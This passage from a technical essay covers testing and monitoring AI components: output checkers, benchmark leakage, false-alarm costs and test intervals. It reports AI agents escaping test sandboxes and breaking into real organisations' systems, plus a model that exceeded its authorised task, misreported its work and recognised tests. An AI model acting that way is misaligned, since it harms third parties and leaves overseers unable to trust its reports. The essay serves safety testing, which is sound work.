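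### Checking each output

Another defence is to check every real output as the component produces it, including any wrong answer that appears only when a trigger is present. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed the theory for ordinary programs. The checker must accept the output of a correct program and reject a wrong output, each with high probability, and it can be used without knowledge of how the program works.

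Checking an answer is worthwhile when it is easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A program can check that a sorted list is in order and still contains the same items without sorting it again. The checksum for matrix multiplication in Lei and colleagues' hardware monitor uses this principle.

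Parts of a learned system may allow similar checks. After an agent receives a stop command, a separate program can watch for new files and cut off the agent's access if any appear. For an emergency brake, a simple program could compare the distance measured by radar with the distance the car needs to stop. The radar check is less complete than Blum and Kannan's checkers, because the radar may miss a pedestrian too, but it doesn't depend on the vision model's training.

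A harm filter's "harmless" labels are harder to check than its "harmful" ones. The filter can support a "harmful" label by quoting the dangerous passage for a person or program to examine, but a "harmless" label has no such passage, so checking it means judging the whole message again. A second filter can do that, but if both were trained on similar data, they will probably miss many of the same messages.

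A checker also needs a safe response to a wrong answer, such as stopping the agent or holding the message for a person to read. Like any monitor, it needs testing, for example with a deliberately wrong output that it should reject.

### When the test becomes the target

A test that people use repeatedly can also lose its value because they start to work towards it. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) connects this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This can happen even if nobody cheats. If an engineer tries many filter settings on the same test messages and keeps the one with the fewest misses, part of its score will be due to luck. The same is true when a team retrains a model until a version passes.

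Training on the test inputs has a much larger effect. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test sets. The model scored highly on some of them without becoming generally more capable.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found signs of the same problem in recent models. After answering a test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to produce other questions from the same test set and their official answers, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers gave no credit for the questions it had reproduced, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models they compared. This correction is deliberately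 harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway.

Changing the test slightly is an easier way to look for the problem and doesn't require the model to recite anything. When the same researchers modified 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred just because the modified tasks were harder. A team can check this by having people, or a model that predates the test, attempt both versions.

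Safety tests are especially prone to this problem because a responsible developer turns each failure found in use into a new test, then improves the model until it passes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this process may also favour models that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught. A harm filter is more likely to learn to block the reported messages but still miss similar ones.

The remedy is to divide the tests into two groups. Engineers can use one group freely for tuning. Someone outside the team keeps the other secret, runs it only before important decisions and reports only whether the component passed. Each use reveals a little about the secret tests, so they have to be replaced from time to time. The held-back pool for per-session tests needs the same protection, and so do the prompts in a change test, because a provider that knew them could tune its model to pass.

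The cost of replacing the secret group of test messages depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the familiar messages but only 90% of fresh ones. A test of 100 fresh messages, with an alarm at five or more misses, would reveal this drop 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Telling 98% from 96% takes about 400 messages, even if the operator accepts missing the difference one time in five. At $1 to write and label each message, each replacement would then cost about $400. Replacing the group also makes results harder to compare over time, because a change in the score may come from the new messages. Running the old and new groups once on the same version of the filter shows how much of the change is due to the messages.

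## What testing costs, what harm it can do and how to schedule it

A test at the start of a session takes computing power, keeps the user waiting and sometimes rejects a sound component. If each call to a harm filter costs a tenth of a cent and takes half a second, the ten-demand test costs one cent and delays the session by five seconds. Sending all ten messages at once cuts the delay to about half a second. People's time usually costs more than computing. At $1 to write and label each message, a pre-deployment test of 2,995 messages costs about $3,000 to prepare and $3 to run.

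Some tests also take the component out of service. A car on a test track can't carry passengers, and a filter that handles one message at a time can't screen real messages while it processes test messages. The operator must then delay the real messages or let them through unchecked.

### False alarms at scale

If the alarm goes off at three misses in ten, a working classifier fails the test in 0.09% of sessions. A service with a million sessions a day would get about 900 false alarms a day. If someone spends ten minutes on each, checking them takes 150 hours a day, enough work for 19 full-time staff.

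Real alarms are then easy to overlook. If a fault has disabled the filter in ten of the million sessions, only about one alarm in 90 is real. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty tasks in the environments where it trains its models. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed real warnings from these monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

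An automatic second test cuts the false alarms that reach a person from 900 a day to fewer than one. After each alarm, software sends the filter ten new messages and calls a person only if the filter fails again. A disabled filter still fails both tests. A filter that catches only half of all hazards fails a single test 95% of the time and both tests 89% of the time.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent tests cost more but leave less time for a fault to do damage, so there is an interval at which the total cost is lowest. Let c be the cost of a test, λ the number of faults a year, d the number of demands a year and H the loss from each failed demand. An operator who tests every τ years spends c/τ a year on tests. The component is in a failed state for a fraction λτ/2 of the time, so it fails λτd/2 demands a year, and the total yearly cost is

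c/τ + λτdH/2.

Lengthening the interval slightly saves c/τ² per unit of time on tests and adds λdH/2 to the expected losses. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

τ = √(2c/(λdH)).

For example, a filter might cost one cent to test, develop one fault a year and receive 1,000 harmful messages a year, each causing a $10,000 loss if it gets through. The best interval between tests is then √(0.02 / 10,000,000) ≈ 0.000045 years, or about 24 minutes. The table gives rounded yearly costs for this interval and three others.

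| Interval | Tests | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $4 | $13,700 | $13,700 |
| One hour | $88 | $570 | $660 |
| 24 minutes | $220 | $230 | $450 |
| One minute | $5,260 | $10 | $5,270 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so a rough estimate of λ is good enough. If faults are really four times as common as the operator thinks, the chosen interval is twice the best one, and the total is 25% higher than necessary.

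The formula leaves out several costs that can be larger than the ones it includes. If each false alarm costs $20 of someone's time, a false alarm rate of 0.09% adds 1.8 cents to the cost of every test, and the best interval rises to 39 minutes. Gaps in protection during the test matter even more. Harmful messages cost about 32 cents a second on average while the filter is off, so a test that switched it off for one second would cost 33 cents in total, and the best interval would be over two hours.

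The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault and that a fault-free filter makes no mistakes. If the test misses a tenth of faults and only a yearly evaluation finds them, the missed faults cost an expected $500,000 a year. If a fault-free filter misses 2% of harmful messages, that costs another $200,000. These sums are so much larger than the $450 that the operator would gain much more by improving the test's coverage or the filter itself than by calculating the interval more precisely.

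Repairs also add about $1,100 a year to the cost if they take an hour and the service stays open meanwhile. Some losses, such as deaths, are hard to price, so an operator can instead set a limit on the probability of failure on demand. With one fault a year and a perfect test, a limit of 1/1000 requires a test at least every 17.5 hours. If the cheapest interval is shorter than that, as it is here, the operator can use it.

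### Testing with fewer model calls

A large service can avoid most of its start-up tests by testing each server instead of each session. If a million daily sessions run on 1,000 servers, testing each server every 24 minutes takes 60,000 tests a day and produces about 50 false alarms instead of 900. Testing by server misses faults that affect only some of a server's sessions, such as when a phone app bypasses the filter.

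Developers can also cut the number of calls within a test. Property testing checks how a model's answers relate to each other, which is useful when nobody knows the correct answer for each input. For example, a model that approves a loan should still approve it if the applicant's salary rises. Each test needs at least two calls to the model, and developers often run thousands of these tests.

LAZ, a testing tool published in 2025, skips calls to a model when they can no longer affect the test's result. In *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis give the example of a model that lands a simulated spacecraft. The test consists of ten landings from one starting point and ten from an easier one, higher above the ground, and the model should succeed at least as often from the easier start. After 15 landings, the model has succeeded six times from the harder start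 and twice from the easier one, with two harder and three easier landings left. It can reach at most five successes from the easier start, so it has already failed the test, and LAZ skips the remaining landings.

Before each call, LAZ works out the range of results that are still possible and stops if they all lead to the same verdict. It also tries the calls in different orders during the first tenth of the tests and keeps the fastest order for the rest. Isychev and colleagues tested LAZ on 32 properties of models that handle credit data, images, text, speech and simulated control tasks. LAZ found as many bugs as the tool it extends, and its median speed was 33% higher. It skipped a median of 30% of the calls and at most 47%, but only about 4% for a simulated walking robot.

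The operator can also stop the ten-demand test once the filter has caught eight messages, because it can no longer miss three of the ten. Testing a sound filter then takes just over eight calls on average, and the false alarm and detection rates don't change. The only loss is that the pooled record grows about a fifth more slowly.

Another way to save calls is to predict some results instead of measuring them. Arif and Hartung (2026) describe a tool called TestifAI, which tests a model on inputs with one or two disturbances, such as blur and low light, and uses the results to predict the model's performance with three or four at once. On five image and language tasks, this cut the number of model calls by 60–80%, with an error of less than 7% in the overall estimate of robustness. Like testing pairs of conditions, though, it can miss blind spots that appear only when three conditions occur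 together.

### When the test does the damage

A test can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to find, as the maintenance check at Lanzarote did. For a dry run, an engineer might set a filter to record messages without blocking them, then forget to change it back.

If this happens after one test in 10,000 and the next test reveals it, the filter is off for one interval in 10,000, however long the interval is. In the example above, that would cost $1,000 a year, more than twice the combined cost of the tests and the faults they are meant to catch. Tests that leave all settings alone are therefore safer. When a test has to change a setting, software can check afterwards that every setting matches the evaluated configuration.

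Testing also gradually uses up physical parts. Every hard stop in front of a foam target wears the tyres and brake pads a little, and a defibrillator's self-tests use some of its battery.

Tests of agents carry a greater risk, because an agent's actions can have effects outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm had left the connection open. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the break-ins.

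Isolation from the internet can fail silently, since most of these exercises ran normally without it. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It had discovered the open connections only in July, so the fault could go unnoticed for about six months. A simple proof test would have been to have a program inside the test environment try to reach an outside address before each run.

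In its August post, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way. Testers should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying that it has no access, and run a monitor that can end the exercise.

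Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. The later assessment also faulted the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Testers therefore can't count on an agent to notice that an exercise has reached real systems.

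Such accidents also disrupt the work of the company that runs the tests. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and resumed them only after adding new safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

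### A layered schedule

Cheap and expensive tests find different faults, so an operator needs several kinds of test. The table gives a testing schedule for a harm filter.

| Test and timing | Finds | Misses | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation, before release and after every declared change | Built-in faults that are common enough to appear in a few thousand demands | Rare triggers, different behaviour outside tests, later faults | Block the release and keep the old version |
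| Change test, before each session | A different model or altered settings | Built-in faults, very small changes, faults outside the model | Retest, then fall back to the evaluated version until a new evaluation |
| Ten test demands, in each session | A disabled or badly damaged filter, including faults outside the model | Mild declines and most blind spots | Retest at once, then block or fall back if the filter fails again |
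| Pooled results, reviewed daily or weekly | Mild declines | Sudden failures before the next review, blind spots outside the test messages | Repeat the full evaluation |

If a provider changes a hosted model without announcing it, a customer who can't return to the old version must stop the service, switch to another model that has already been evaluated, or accept the risk of using the changed model until its evaluation is finished. It is better to decide this in advance than during an outage.

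Whether to block immediately or retest first depends on how often alarms are real. In the earlier example, a disabled filter costs about $19 a minute. If half of all alarms are real, leaving the filter in use after an alarm costs an expected $9.50 a minute, so the operator should block at once unless the service is worth more than that. If only one alarm in 90 is real, the expected cost is about 21 cents a minute, and a retest of a few seconds usually makes sense. The operator must set the number of retests beforehand, because a faulty filter will eventually pass by luck given enough attempts. Passing a retest doesn't rule out an intermittent fault, so the first failure should stay in the pooled record.

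A fallback can also have latent failures. If an older model has been idle for months, it may no longer load or may lack a setting that the current software requires. The operator should send it test demands too, ideally by occasionally switching a small share of traffic to it.

Pooling works much faster for a large service. A million sessions a day with ten demands each give ten million results, enough to measure the daily miss rate to within about 0.01 percentage points if the results are independent. If the filter stops working on one server in 1,000, the overall miss rate rises from 2% to about 2.1%, which would be obvious in the daily total. The operator has to break the results down by server to find the faulty one, and breaking them down by app and language can reveal other local faults.

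The full evaluation is the most thorough test in the schedule, but it can miss a serious problem if nobody thinks to test for it. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how its models would behave in the July incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and with some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real, but has since added one.

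### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests before release protect users only if the developer acts on the results. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI introduced a blocking alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. In a public example of a test stopping a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October, on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always accurately report what it had done.

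GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but press reports did not name the evaluations. The model had also improved in some ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A developer who looked only at an average score might have released the model, because gains in persistence could have hidden the decline in safety.

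Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an update, depending on the intended date in October. Outsiders can't tell how much harm scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra prevented, since nobody saw how it would have behaved in general use.

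OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the replacement did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to trust.

Comparing each version with the one before is useful, but it can miss small declines that add up. If each of ten updates raises a filter's miss rate by a tenth, a few thousand test demands would probably not reveal any single increase, yet the rate would rise from 2% to 5.2% overall. The developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that applies to every version.
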